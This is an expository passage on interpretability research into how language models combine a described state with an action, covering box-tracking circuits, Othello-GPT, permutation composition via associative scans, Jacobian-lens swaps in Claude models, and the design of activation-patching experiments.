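Tang and colleagues used *path patching* to find the parts of the network that handle PUT. Path patching is a form of activation patching that replaces the output of one attention head only along its route to a chosen later component. An experimenter first looks for the heads that directly affect the answer, then for the heads that affect those, and so on backwards.

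Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, had already done this for boxes whose contents never change. They found 72 heads in Llama-7B that matched the full model's 66% accuracy with all other heads switched off. The heads fall into four groups, labelled A to D working back from the answer. Tang and colleagues found four corresponding groups for PUT.

When the prompt contains "Put the watch into Box 1", the Group D heads act first. In early layers, they store the watch's place in the order of the text, its order ID, at the "1" of that sentence. In the middle layers, Group C attends from the "1" of the query to the earlier "1" and copies the order ID. Group B then moves the ID to the final "the". In later layers, Group A uses the ID as the pointer in a lookback, finding the word "watch" in the text and raising its logit.

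The same thing happens for an object in the description. In CodeLlama-13B, the circuits for described objects and for PUT objects shared a good number of heads in Groups A and B but few in C and D. Group D still had much the same function in both circuits. When Tang and colleagues swapped one group at a time between them, swapping Group D did the least damage. The two circuits also used the same directions in the residual stream to send order IDs to the last token. For the later layers, then, "Put the watch into Box 1" works much like another line of the description, "the watch is in Box 1".

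PUT therefore doesn't seem to update a stored list of contents. The model binds the pen to Box 1 in one place and the watch to Box 1 in another, and the query can retrieve either. CodeLlama-13B's mistakes are consistent with this. After a single PUT, it usually listed only the objects from the description or only the object from the PUT sentence, and it gave the full contents in about 19% of cases. If the model had added the watch to a list with the pen, it would presumably have listed them together more often.

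### How REMOVE works

Removal is harder to trace, because its effect is the absence of a word. Counterfactual prompts for removal are also hard to write, because many variations describe something impossible, such as taking out an object that isn't there. Tang and colleagues first compared objects' scores in prompts with and without a REMOVE sentence.

In CodeLlama-13B, adding the sentence raised the logits of most objects, sometimes including the removed one. But the removed object gained the least, so it fell in the ranking. The model thus suppresses it only relative to the other objects. This resembles the earlier example of the clock and the jar, in which state and action contribute separately.

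Surprisingly, removing an object from one box also affected queries about other boxes. Suppose the apple is in Box 1, the sentence removes it from Box 1, and the query asks about Box 0. The removal has no bearing on the answer, but the apple still became a less likely answer relative to the other objects. Tang and colleagues found this in most of the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models they tested, including some with no training on code. They call it *global* removal, because the model suppresses the object whichever box the sentence names. The original box task can't reveal this problem because each object is in only one box at a time, so once it has been removed, it is never the right answer for any box.

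In most of the models, the object dropped further when the removal was from the queried box than when it was from another box. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models also have a box-specific mechanism, but that it is too weak to overcome the global removal mechanism.

They then looked for a signal that marks an object as removed. For each of the 700 combinations of object and box, they trained a probe to classify the object as never in the box, currently in it, or removed from it. In a REMOVE sentence, the probes could decode this status at the object's name and at the box number, most clearly around layers 5 to 10. The signal at the box number was weaker in sentences that came after many other operations. The signal also did not accumulate across removals. After two removals, the probes could not reliably decode the first one from the second sentence.

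### Erasing the tag

To test whether the model uses this signal, Tang and colleagues erased it and let the model finish the prompt. The method removes from a vector h the part that the probe reads. For a single probe direction w of length 1, the new vector is

h′ = h − (w · h)w

Then w · h′ = 0, so the probe gets no signal from h′, while the rest of the vector stays the same. If there are several directions, the method removes all of them. The researchers did this in one layer at a time, using 100 correctly answered prompts for each operation. For REMOVE, the erasure counted as a success if the removed object reappeared in the answer and the other objects in the box stayed.

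When the signal at the object's name was erased in early layers, the model answered as if the object were still in the box. Erasing the signal at the box number had no effect, although the probes had detected it there just as clearly. The researchers also tried erasing it at the box number in many layers at once, reversing it, and strengthening the opposite signal, "the object is in the box", but none of these worked. Llama-3.1-70B behaved the same way. The model therefore has a signal at the box number that could have linked the removal to that box, but it uses the signal at the object's name instead.

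For PUT, by contrast, erasing the signal worked best at the box number, where Group D stores the object's order ID, and only partly at the object's name. MOVE behaved like a removal from one box and a PUT into the other, and the removal had the same fault.

The erasure experiment is the study's best evidence for what REMOVE does, since it changes the model's answer and locates the tag at a particular word. It does not show how the tag takes effect later. Tang and colleagues tested whether the last token picks up the tag as an order ID, as it does with PUT, but their best patch produced the predicted answer in only about 15% of cases.

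### Three predicted failures

If a removal marks the object and not its place, a model should fail on prompts where the place matters. Tang and colleagues wrote three kinds of prompt that the original box task doesn't contain, with 300 examples of each:

- Removal from the wrong box: the hat is in Box 3, and someone removes the hat from Box 0. Box 3 should still contain the hat.
- The same object in two boxes: there is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3, and someone removes the pill from Box 0. Box 3 should still contain its pill.
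- Reintroduction: someone removes the peach from Box 1, then puts the peach in Box 0. Box 0 should contain the peach.

They counted how often the model wrongly left the object out. For those failures, they erased the tag at the object's name in the REMOVE sentence and counted how often the model then included the object. They reported the result for the single layer that worked best.

| Prompt | Failures, CodeLlama-13B | Failures, Llama-3.1-70B | Repaired, CodeLlama-13B | Repaired, Llama-3.1-70B |
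|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Same object in two boxes | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Reintroduction | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

CodeLlama-13B failed on more than half the prompts of every kind. Research on a model's internals rarely predicts specific mistakes that no existing test had shown, so this result makes the account of REMOVE much more convincing. CodeLlama-13B often lists a box's contents incompletely, so it might leave out a pill for reasons unrelated to a tag. But erasing the tag brought the missing object back in about 60% to 75% of the failures where the place mattered, so the tag must have caused many of them.

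Removal from the wrong box is the least clear of the three tests. Nobody can remove a hat from a box that doesn't contain it, so a human reader might assume that the writer meant Box 3. The test with two pills is fairer because its instruction makes sense, and both models failed it less often.

Passing either of these tests would not show that a model combines the removal with the state. The model could pass by detecting that the removal involves Box 0 while the question is about Box 3, and ignoring the removal. So the failures show that models often don't make even this simpler comparison between the action and the question.

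### What changes with scale

Llama-3.1-70B failed on reintroduction at a rate of only 0.01, or about three prompts in 300, so its repair rate of 0.50 is based on too few cases to mean much. A tag that suppressed the peach for the rest of the prompt would have made the model fail on these prompts. In the larger model, the later PUT evidently outweighs the earlier removal.

On the other two tests, the larger model did better than CodeLlama-13B but still failed often. A rule that the latest sentence naming an object decides its location would explain this uneven improvement. In the reintroduction prompts, the latest mention of the peach puts it in Box 0, so the rule gives the right answer. In the prompts with the hat and the pills, the latest mention is a removal, so the rule wrongly leaves the object out. A model that partly followed this rule would take account of the order of events but not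 always of where they happened. Tang and colleagues didn't test for this rule, but CodeLlama-13B's results fit their explanation of the low repair rate, which is that reintroduction requires a model to put several operations in order and that erasing one tag can't supply the order.

Size may not be the only reason for the difference, because the two models also come from different generations and had different training data. Adding two worked examples to the prompt more than tripled Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on boxes with one operation, and in CodeLlama-13B it changed how the effect of a removal spread to neighbouring boxes. Both models are now more than two years old, and newer models, or the same models with worked examples, might fail less often on all three tests.

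### A non-sequential method for a sequential task

Tang and colleagues conclude that language models "solve a fundamentally sequential task using a non-sequential strategy". A person with real boxes would carry out the operations one after another. The models instead leave each operation where it is in the text, with its own label or tag, and collect the relevant ones in parallel when the question names a box.

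The method works as well as it does partly because the box task is less sequential than it looks. Every operation names its object, and there is only one of each object. An object is in Box 1 if the latest sentence about it puts it there. A model can check this for all objects at once, without working out the intermediate states. Swaps are harder because they don't name the objects that move. Even so, Oh and Demberg (2026) found in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models* that Gemma and Llama models handle a swap mainly when the question comes, which agrees with Tang and colleagues' findings.

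## The view that models compose actions into a state layer by layer

To track a red cup through several instructions such as "swap the first cup with the second", a model has to combine the swaps, because no single sentence gives the cup's final position. Some transformers can do this in a single forward pass, with each layer combining short runs of swaps into longer ones until one run covers the whole series.

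### Boards inside a game-playing model

Before this finding, Li, Nye and Andreas had argued in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) that models represent the state of a described world. Their evidence included the beaker experiment that Kim and Schuster later reanalysed. The probes in that experiment nearly always failed when state and action both mattered.

Better evidence came from *Emergent World Representations* (2023), in which Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It has eight layers and about 25 million parameters, and the version researchers usually study was trained on 20 million games of random legal play. Each token names the square of one move, so the model's input never included the board.

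Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. *MetaOthello* (2026) writes this as an update rule that maps a move and a board to the next board, which is the transition function s' = f(s, a) in different notation. The same move flips different discs on different boards, so computing the next board requires using the move and the current board jointly.

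Probes could read the board from Othello-GPT's vectors. Non-linear probes got 1.7% to 4.6% of squares wrong in the deeper layers, while linear probes got more than 20% wrong. The researchers edited the vectors so that the probes read a different board, such as one with a single disc flipped. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board.

A non-linear probe is a small neural network, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such a probe might itself have computed the board. Later work in 2023 largely removed this worry by labelling discs "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. With these labels, linear probes were over 99% accurate from the end of layer four, according to Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. Editing the model's activations along these linear directions also changed the predicted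 moves.

Accuracy alone can exaggerate how much the model updates the board, because many discs keep their original colour and a model can work out who placed them from the list of moves. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) therefore scored the Othello probes against a board on which no disc ever flips. The claim that the model represents the real board was best supported when the probes used the labels "mine" and "yours".

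### A bag of heuristics

The edits show that Othello-GPT uses a representation of the board, but not how it computes one. One objection to the work is that the model has no general rule for flipping discs, only a "bag of heuristics", meaning many local rules that are right often enough. In an example from Singh and colleagues, a neuron in layer 1 marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs" if a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The neuron does not check the colours of the discs on B4 and C4, as a correct rule would. It depends only on whether the squares are occupied, which a model can read from the earlier moves without tracking flips.

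To find more such rules, Singh and colleagues fitted small decision trees that predict each neuron's activity from the board and the latest move. The trees worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. The team then switched off neurons whose rules matched a particular pattern of discs that makes a square legal. Outside the centre of the board, the square's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% when a different pattern made the same square legal. The rules therefore affect the model's predictions, but the model can usually predict the same move in other ways.

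This objection is stronger against the claim that the model runs a single algorithm than against the claim that it uses state and action together. A neuron that responds to a certain move only when certain discs are present combines an action with part of the state. But a collection of local rules may fail on boards unlike those in training. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the model trained on random games put little probability on illegal moves, though the figure rose to 7.1% by move 58. A version trained on championship games was much less reliable. They cite Vafa and colleagues' finding that this version can predict a move after one opening and reject the same move after another opening that leads to the same board. As with the taxi routes, the model trained on random sequences tracked the state better.

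An Othello game can last 60 moves and the model has only eight layers, so it can't apply one move per layer. It also can't update the finished board from the previous move, because that board becomes available only in the higher layers, where the next board should also be nearly finished. To find out what transformers do instead, researchers needed a task with simpler rules.

### Permutations as actions

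Li, Guo and Andreas used rearrangements of a row of objects. Each action is a *permutation*, a rule that sends the object in each place to a new place (or leaves it where it is). The state is the order of the objects after all the actions so far. The row always starts in the same order, so the actions alone determine the state:

s_t = a_0 a_1 … a_t

Here the product means "do a_0, then a_1", and so on. *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix Scannable Models* (2025) describes the version with five objects as the formal counterpart of the cups-and-balls puzzle. This version is a useful test case because many other state-tracking problems, including evaluating logical expressions, can be rewritten in this form.

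The researchers generated a million sequences of 100 permutations for three objects, which have 6 possible orders, and for five objects, which have 120. In most experiments they took Pythia-160M, a 12-layer model already trained on ordinary text, and trained it further to give the correct state after every action. A single forward pass therefore had to produce 100 states.

### Four swaps in two rounds

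Suppose three cups, A, B and C, stand in a row and someone makes four swaps. The obvious method works from left to right:

| Step | Places swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B C |
| 1 | first and second | B A C |
| 2 | second and third | B C A |
| 3 | first and third | A C B |
| 4 | first and second | C A B |

Each row depends on the row above, so this takes four steps, one after another.

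A model can also combine the swaps before applying them to the cups. Swap 1 followed by swap 2 moves the first cup to third place and the other two up by one. Swap 3 followed by swap 4 does the same. Neither result depends on the other, so a model can work out both at once. In the next round it combines them. The first pair of swaps changes ABC to BCA, and the second changes BCA to CAB, the same answer as before.

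The second method needs two rounds because each round halves the number of items left to combine. Eight swaps need three rounds, 100 actions need seven, and n actions need about log₂ n. If each layer does one round, a 12-layer model has enough layers for seven rounds but not for 100 steps in a row. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* describes the same method for checking whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s, with the first layer combining pairs, the second combining groups of four, and so on.

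Grouping the actions this way gives the right answer because composing permutations is *associative*, meaning the brackets can go anywhere as long as the actions stay in order. For example, (a_0 a_1)(a_2 a_3) has the same effect as doing the four actions one at a time. This method is called an *associative scan*.

The first round produces a combined action, not a state. "First to last, others up" works for any starting order and doesn't say where any cup is. A model that uses this method combines the actions with each other first, and gets a state only when it applies the combined action to the starting order. Actions on the locked file can be combined in the same way. "Toggle, toggle" amounts to "do nothing", and "toggle, lock" amounts to "lock", whether the file starts open or locked.

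This also limits what the study can show about whether models use a state and an action together. The starting order never changes, so the model doesn't have to read it from the prompt. The experiments test how a model combines many actions, but not how it combines them with a described starting state that varies between prompts.

### Four algorithms and their signatures

Li, Guo and Andreas considered four algorithms and predicted the probing and patching results for each. Their patching experiment used two sequences that differed only in the first action and so ended in different states. In the corrupted run, they replaced all of one layer's activations, from the first position up to a chosen position, with those from the clean run. If this restored the clean answer, the information that the last position still needed was among the replaced activations.

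In low layers, patching a short stretch is enough, because the effect of the first action hasn't moved far. In higher layers, the stretch has to be longer. The rate at which it grows depends on the algorithm:

| Algorithm | What the layers do | Stretch that the patch must cover | States that a probe can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Apply one more action per layer | Grows by one position per layer | One more per layer |
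| Parallel | Compute every state in a fixed number of layers | Very short at first, then suddenly the whole sequence | All of them after those layers |
| Associative | Join neighbouring groups of actions | Doubles with each layer | Twice as many per layer |
| Parity-associative | Compute parity early and the rest by joining groups | A mixture of the parallel and associative patterns | Twice as many per layer, but parity for all of them early on |

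By layer 6, a probe should be able to read about 64 of the 100 states in an ideal associative model but only about 6 in a sequential one.

In the associative algorithm, position t after layer l contains the combined effect of the last 2^l actions. If h(t, l) is what the position contains, the rule is

h(t, l) = h(t − 2^(l−1), l − 1) · h(t, l − 1)

With the four cup swaps, the fourth position attends one place back in the first layer and combines swaps 3 and 4. In the second layer, it attends two places back, to the second position, which by then contains swaps 1 and 2 combined, and so it combines all four. Every position does this at the same time, so one pass can give the state after every action.

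*Parity* is whether a permutation takes an odd or an even number of swaps. It is much easier to compute than the full state, because a model can count the odd permutations in any order. The cup example has four swaps, so the final order must be ABC, BCA or CAB, the three even orders. Parity rules out half of the orders, leaving 3 of 6 for three objects and 60 of 120 for five. The parity-associative algorithm computes parity first, then finds the remaining information by joining groups.

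### What the trained models learned

Some of the trained models matched the associative pattern, and the rest matched the parity-associative pattern. Li, Guo and Andreas found no evidence of the sequential or the parallel algorithm, even though a parallel one is possible in theory for three objects. The same models showed an associative pattern under probing and under patching.

Splitting the patching results by parity revealed the shortcut. When the clean and corrupted sequences ended in states of the same parity, both groups of models showed the doubling pattern. When the parities differed, the associative models still showed it, but the parity-associative models showed something close to the parallel pattern, with parity settled in about layers 3 to 5. Patching between the two boundaries made these models output states with the wrong parity. In the three-object task, probes at around the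 second layer gave the correct state a probability of about one third, the same as guessing among the three orders with the right parity.

The attention heads also fit this explanation. Some early heads in the parity-associative models attended mostly to odd permutations. In the three-object task, the clearest such head favoured odd permutations at 90.1% of the sequence lengths tested, while no head in the associative model exceeded 3.3%. In the associative models, attention formed a rough tree, with later layers attending to fewer positions, further back. Deleting the vector at any one position did great damage in early layers, but in later layers only a few widely spaced positions mattered.

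These patterns are good evidence against one step per layer. But Li, Guo and Andreas point out that a signature is necessary but not sufficient for its algorithm, so the real mechanism could be messier. In the parity-associative models, the part that computes information beyond parity seems brittle and may rely partly on memorised cases.

The order of the training examples alone could determine which algorithm a model learned. Model size made little difference. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two algorithms, while Pythia models tended to learn the associative one if they were pretrained on ordinary text and the parity-associative one otherwise. The researchers could also steer a model toward the parity-associative algorithm by first training it to predict parity, or toward the associative one by first training it on artificial documents with recurring topics.

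### How the parity shortcut fails on long sequences

Both kinds of model were nearly perfect up to a certain sequence length and then got worse abruptly. In associative models, accuracy on parity and on the full state fell below 98% at the same length, whereas in parity-associative models, accuracy on the full state fell first. The associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than the parity-associative models did.

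In a further experiment, Li, Guo and Andreas lengthened the training sequences in stages. All five models mastered sequences of 25 actions. The models that had learned the associative algorithm could then extend what they had learned to 50 actions, but those that had learned the parity shortcut could not. Computing parity is an easy way for a model to improve early on, but it leaves the harder part of the problem unsolved.

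Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, measured what remains after the exact state is lost. They trained small transformers from scratch on sequences of 100 permutations. Beyond the length that a model could track exactly, it often kept only the parity and spread its predictions almost evenly over the states that shared it. Its accuracy was then one divided by the number of those states:

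| Objects | Possible orders | Orders of each parity | Expected accuracy when parity is right | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 33.3% | 33.3–33.4% |
| 4 | 24 | 12 | 8.3% | 8.3–8.4% |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 1.7% | about 1.7% |

Shuffling the earlier actions barely changed the predictions at these lengths, as expected if the model counts odd permutations and ignores their order. More training helped little. After five million updates, a four-object model could reliably track only the first 9 actions. From position 17 onwards, it got the parity right 99.67% of the time, but in those cases it gave the exact order only 8.28% of the time.

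These transformers had four layers, far fewer than Pythia-160M, so the results don't show that every transformer will lose track of the state so soon. But a model can appear to follow a long series of actions after it has lost most of the state. The four-object model, for example, would score almost perfectly on a test that checked only parity.

If a file's lock can only be toggled, its final state depends only on its starting state and whether the number of toggles is odd or even. Counting fails once "lock" is added as an action, because "toggle, lock" leaves the file locked and "lock, toggle" leaves it open.

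### From training tasks to ordinary language

All the evidence so far comes from models trained on the task itself. Othello-GPT was trained only on Othello, and Zhang and Li's models only on permutations. Pythia-160M had already been trained on ordinary text, but it learned to track permutations from examples that gave the correct state after every action, which ordinary text seldom does.

*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) turned the permutations into records of a coding session that changes variables and sometimes prints their values, so that models could learn the task by predicting the next token, as they do with ordinary text. Transformers failed at this version, while some recurrent networks, which carry a state forward from token to token, did well. This suggests that transformers can fail to learn the associative algorithm from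 code even though they can represent it.

Tang and colleagues found no layer-by-layer build-up of states on the box task. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether language models use their two algorithms to follow situations described in natural language. The permutation studies therefore show that transformers can learn to compose long series of actions within a pass, but not that general-purpose models do so.

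### Replacing an intermediate result in Claude

Some of that evidence comes from Claude models that Anthropic had not trained specially for the tests. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for intermediate results that a model computes but doesn't write down. One prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model has to identify the animal and then recall how many legs it has, but the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

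The researchers used a method called the *Jacobian lens*. For each token in the vocabulary, it finds a direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later. It finds these directions by measuring how small changes in a layer affect the model's later outputs and averaging the effects over a thousand texts. An experimenter can then read which tokens are active at a layer, or swap the strengths of two tokens, such as "spider" and "ant", without changing the rest of the vector.

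In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider". When Gurnee and colleagues replaced it with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They made the same kind of replacement on 50 prompts that each required an unstated intermediate fact. The top answer changed to match the replacement in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The direction for "spider" might already contain some of the answer "8". To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate word with swapping the answer directly. The intermediate swaps took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 percent, so the model seems to identify the animal before it computes the number of legs.

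In another test, they estimated a vector for each intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into a part that the lens directions could represent and a remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder, which was most of the vector, did so in 28%, and in 6% when they stopped it from affecting the lens directions in later layers. This makes it unlikely that the lens shows only a by-product of a calculation that happens elsewhere.

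The model can use the same intermediate result for different questions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, describes four questions about France. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and Yuan. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the replacement produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for numbers.

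These results are not direct evidence for a transition function, because a spider is not a state that an action changes. Some of the answers could also come from adding separate contributions, as with the Colosseum in Italy. For example, "China" and "capital" could each raise the score of Beijing. The timing of the swaps shows that the country or animal comes before the answer, but it doesn't rule out this kind of addition.

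Arithmetic is closer to state tracking. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 answered 49. The expression can be read as a number that starts at 4, increases by 17, doubles and then increases by 7. At the last token, the lens showed 21 as the top result about 71% of the way through the network, then 42 about 8% further up, and 49 only in the final layers. Gurnee and colleagues report that activation patching confirmed the order. Simple addition of scores can't easily explain this, because the effect of doubling depends on the number being doubled.

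21 and 42 are intermediate states, unlike the combined swaps in Li, Guo and Andreas's models. Opus 4.5 seems to have worked from left to right here, which is feasible with three operations and many layers but would not be feasible with a hundred operations.

Gurnee and colleagues tested how much Sonnet 4.5 relies on the most active lens directions by removing the ten strongest at each position over a wide band of layers. The model's accuracy on the prompts with an unstated intermediate fact fell to nearly zero, but it did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions and on finding answers in a passage. Its performance on maths problems fell much less when it wrote out its reasoning.

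The example most like a toggle concerns a choice between A and B. The prompt contains a series of past choices ending in A and a statement that the last outcome made the model "happy" or "sad". The model must then repeat its choice or switch. The lens showed "repeat" in one case and "switch" in the other, and swapping them changed the answer from A to B or from B to A. A is the old state, and "repeat" and "switch" correspond to "do nothing" and "toggle".

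This covers only half of the toggle's table, because the previous choice is A in both prompts. A model that linked "repeat" with A and "switch" with B would give the same results. If the model combined the previous choice with the instruction, the same "switch" direction would produce A when the previous choice was B.

The lens also can't show how the model connects concepts. Gurnee and colleagues note that a readout containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model binds them together. Similarly, in a prompt about two files, a readout with "locked" and "toggle" would not show whether the model had connected the toggle with the right file.

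## What activation patching can show about joint use of state and action

Li, Raman and colleagues, and Tang and colleagues all patched activations, but they disagree about how models handle a state and an action. Part of their disagreement is about which patching result would count as joint use. A small example with a lock makes this question precise.

### The two-by-two test

A file starts locked or unlocked, and someone either toggles the lock or leaves it alone, which gives four prompts. For each one, an experimenter records the log-odds of "locked", meaning the logit of "locked" minus the logit of "unlocked". The number is positive when the model prefers "locked". These invented values describe a model that gets all four prompts right:

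| | Left alone | Toggled |
|---|---|---|
| Starts locked | +3 | −3 |
| Starts unlocked | −3 | +3 |

Toggling lowers the log-odds by 6 if the file started locked and raises them by 6 if it started unlocked. The *interaction* measures how far the action's effect depends on the state. With L for the log-odds,

interaction = [L(locked, left alone) − L(locked, toggled)] − [L(unlocked, left alone) − L(unlocked, toggled)]

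= [3 − (−3)] − [(−3) − 3] = 12

In a model that only adds a state effect and an action effect, the state effect cancels inside each bracket. Both brackets then equal the difference between the effects of leaving the lock alone and toggling it, so the interaction is always 0. Four right answers always give an interaction above 0, so such a model can't get all four right.

A model could still get three of the four answers right, scoring 75% on this test, without using state and action jointly. For example, if its log-odds are +1 and −1 for the locked file and −1 and −3 for the unlocked one, the interaction is 0 and only the last answer is wrong.

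The calculation has to use log-odds because probabilities can create an interaction where there is none. For example, log-odds of 6, 3, 3 and 0 have no interaction (6 − 3 − 3 + 0 = 0), but the corresponding probabilities, about 0.998, 0.953, 0.953 and 0.5, have an interaction of −0.41.

A positive interaction is also not enough to show that a model combines state and action. If someone locks the file instead of toggling it, the right answer is "locked" in both rows, and log-odds of +3 there give an interaction of 6. But a model could get this right without using the starting state whenever the action is "locks". The toggle is a stricter test because its effect has to change sign with the starting state.

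### Finding where the two meet

If a model passes the two-by-two test in a single forward pass, it must combine the state and the action somewhere in that pass. Patching can help find where. The experimenter copies an activation from a *donor* run into a *recipient* run and checks the recipient's answer.

Take a donor file that starts unlocked and gets toggled, so that the donor's answer is "locked". The table gives the log-odds that a perfect patch would produce in three recipients, depending on what the patched site carries:

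| Recipient | Before the patch | Site carries only the state | Site carries only the action | Site carries the finished result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked, left alone | +3 | −3 | −3 | +3 |
| Unlocked, left alone | −3 | −3 | +3 | +3 |
| Locked, toggled | −3 | +3 | −3 | +3 |

Patching a site that carries only the action changes "left alone" to "toggled", so in the first two rows the model's answer changes from locked to unlocked for the locked file and from unlocked to locked for the unlocked one. Patching a site that carries the finished result makes the model give the donor's answer for every recipient, whatever the recipient's state.

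The top row is especially useful for showing that the patch doesn't just copy the donor's answer. The donor and the recipient both answer "locked", so copying would leave the recipient's answer unchanged, but a patch that moves only the state or only the action changes it to "unlocked".

To find where the model combines the state and the action, the experimenter repeats the patch at each position and layer. At the word "toggles", the lowest layers should carry only the action. If patching a higher layer at that word gives every recipient the donor's answer, the model has combined the two there. If the word carries only the action at every layer, and the result first appears at the last token, the model has combined them at the end of the prompt.

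The important evidence is where the result first appears, because any model that answers correctly has the finished result at the last token in its top layer. Li, Guo and Andreas left the last token out of one of their patching methods for a similar reason. That token contains everything the model has accumulated, so patching it almost always destroys the prediction without revealing which other tokens contributed.

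The table doesn't distinguish a vector that combines the donor's state and action from one that holds them separately. In both cases, copying the whole vector would make every recipient answer "locked". The vector could easily hold them separately at the last token, just after attention has fetched both facts and before a feedforward layer has combined them. Telling the two cases apart requires patching only part of the vector, which has its own problems.

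*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of looped transformers, includes swaps in which the recipient receives a different state, e, but keeps its own operator, r. The predicted next state is r(e), the result of applying the recipient's action to the transplanted state. For a lock, patching in "unlocked" while the recipient keeps "toggle" should produce "locked".

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) patches activations from a donor run into a recipient run, where each run applies two functions in a row, and scores four possible answers. Two are the runs' original answers, g(f(x)) for the recipient and g′(f(x′)) for the donor. The other two are mixed answers. g(f(x′)) combines the donor's input with the recipient's last function, and g′(f(x)) combines the recipient's input with the donor's last function. A rise in the score of either mixed answer indicates that the patch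 moved one part of the donor's computation and not its finished result.

In one case, the researchers patched an activation from a task that adds 10 and doubles (the donor) into one that adds 100 and doubles (the recipient). The patch mainly lowered the score of the recipient's answer and raised the score of the donor's. They concluded that the activation may have contained only the donor's finished answer. Under a simpler measure, such as whether the output moved towards the donor's, this result would have looked like evidence of an intermediate step.

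Zhang and Li tested a numerical version of joint use in a companion task to their permutation research, where the effect of the current step depends on an earlier count. They changed that count by 2 and kept the current token and everything after it the same. They expected the step's contribution to change by the change in the count multiplied by v, a value at the current position. A model that added separate effects of the count and the current step would not produce this product.

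### The same-action objection

The main evidence that models do not combine state and action comes from the "different states, same action" test of Li, Raman and colleagues. In their clean sequence, a A b B c A d B a A, action A leads from a to b and from c to d. The corrupted sequence changes only the fifth letter, from c to a. They conclude that neither the changed state nor, "more notably", the action reliably reaches the last token.

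If patching between two runs with the same action A changes nothing, that doesn't show whether the model copied A to the last token, because patching can reveal only what differs between the runs. If the model copied A perfectly, both runs would contain the same record of A at that token, and swapping the records would have no effect. The patch would also have no effect if the model hadn't copied A at all.

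Heimersheim and Nanda give a similar example with the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not components that make the answer a country, because both prompts call for one.

The current state doesn't change either, since both sequences end in "a A". In terms of the lock, the two prompts are in the same cell of the table. The change is in the history from which the model has to learn the rule. The experiment therefore tests whether the model responds to a change in the recorded transitions, not whether A has a different effect when the current state is different.

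In the printed example for the other test, with irrelevant actions, the two sequences have the same actions in the same order, apart from one extra C. Neither test's printed example changes an action while keeping the state fixed. Li, Raman and colleagues nevertheless report for both experiments that the models "fail to route action information to the last token".

Their best reply would be that a model that uses state-action pairs has to represent them somewhere, and an obvious place is the A right after the changed letter. If the model had combined the state and action there, that position would contain "A from c" in one run and "A from a" in the other, and patching it could transfer that difference even though the letter A is the same in both runs. Joint use also requires both the state and the action, so if the state never reaches the place where the model chooses its answer, it hardly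 matters whether the action does.

The weak effect of the changed state is evidence that these models made little use of the recorded pairs, which supports part of the paper's conclusion. It does not show whether the action reached the last token. This inference also requires the clean and corrupted prompts to produce clearly different scores before patching. If the clean answer's logit were 5.0 in one run and 4.9 in the other, a random change of 0.05 would look like half of the full effect.

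A better automaton would have another action, C, that swaps A's destinations, leading from a to d and from c to b. After showing all four transitions, the experimenter could change the final action while keeping the final state, then change the final state while keeping the action. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) separates its variables this way for multiple-choice questions, using one set of prompts that changes the symbol of the correct option and another that changes its content. The paper also warns that the counterfactual prompt "essentially defines the task".

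### Why a real effect can fail to appear

**The model may not be able to do the task.** Li, Raman and colleagues meant to patch reasonably competent models, but their heat maps include the largest TinyStories model, which had nonzero accuracy on the automaton only in isolated pockets. If a model rarely finds the next state, a patch that moves no state information can't show how a successful model would find that state.

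Tang and colleagues avoided this by keeping only prompts on which the model got the first object right, which matters a good deal for weak models. On boxes with a single PUT, they found that Gemma-2-2B got the first object right 62% of the time but listed the full contents correctly only 1% of the time. It answered "key" in about 15% of all cases, apparently because "contains the key" is a common phrase. Their circuit therefore describes how the model finds a first object, not how it lists a box's contents.

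Keeping only the prompts that the model answers correctly works less well for a lock, because a model that guesses is right half the time. A better filter keeps a file only if the model answers all four of its prompts correctly. No additive model can pass this filter, and random guessing passes it only one time in sixteen.

Patching in only one direction can miss a component. For example, a door opens only if it is unlocked and someone pushes it. Both are true in the clean run, and neither is true in the corrupted run. Restoring either fact alone in the corrupted run leaves the door closed, so an experimenter who only restores activations one at a time could conclude that neither fact matters. Corrupting either fact in the clean run keeps the door from opening, which shows that both matter.

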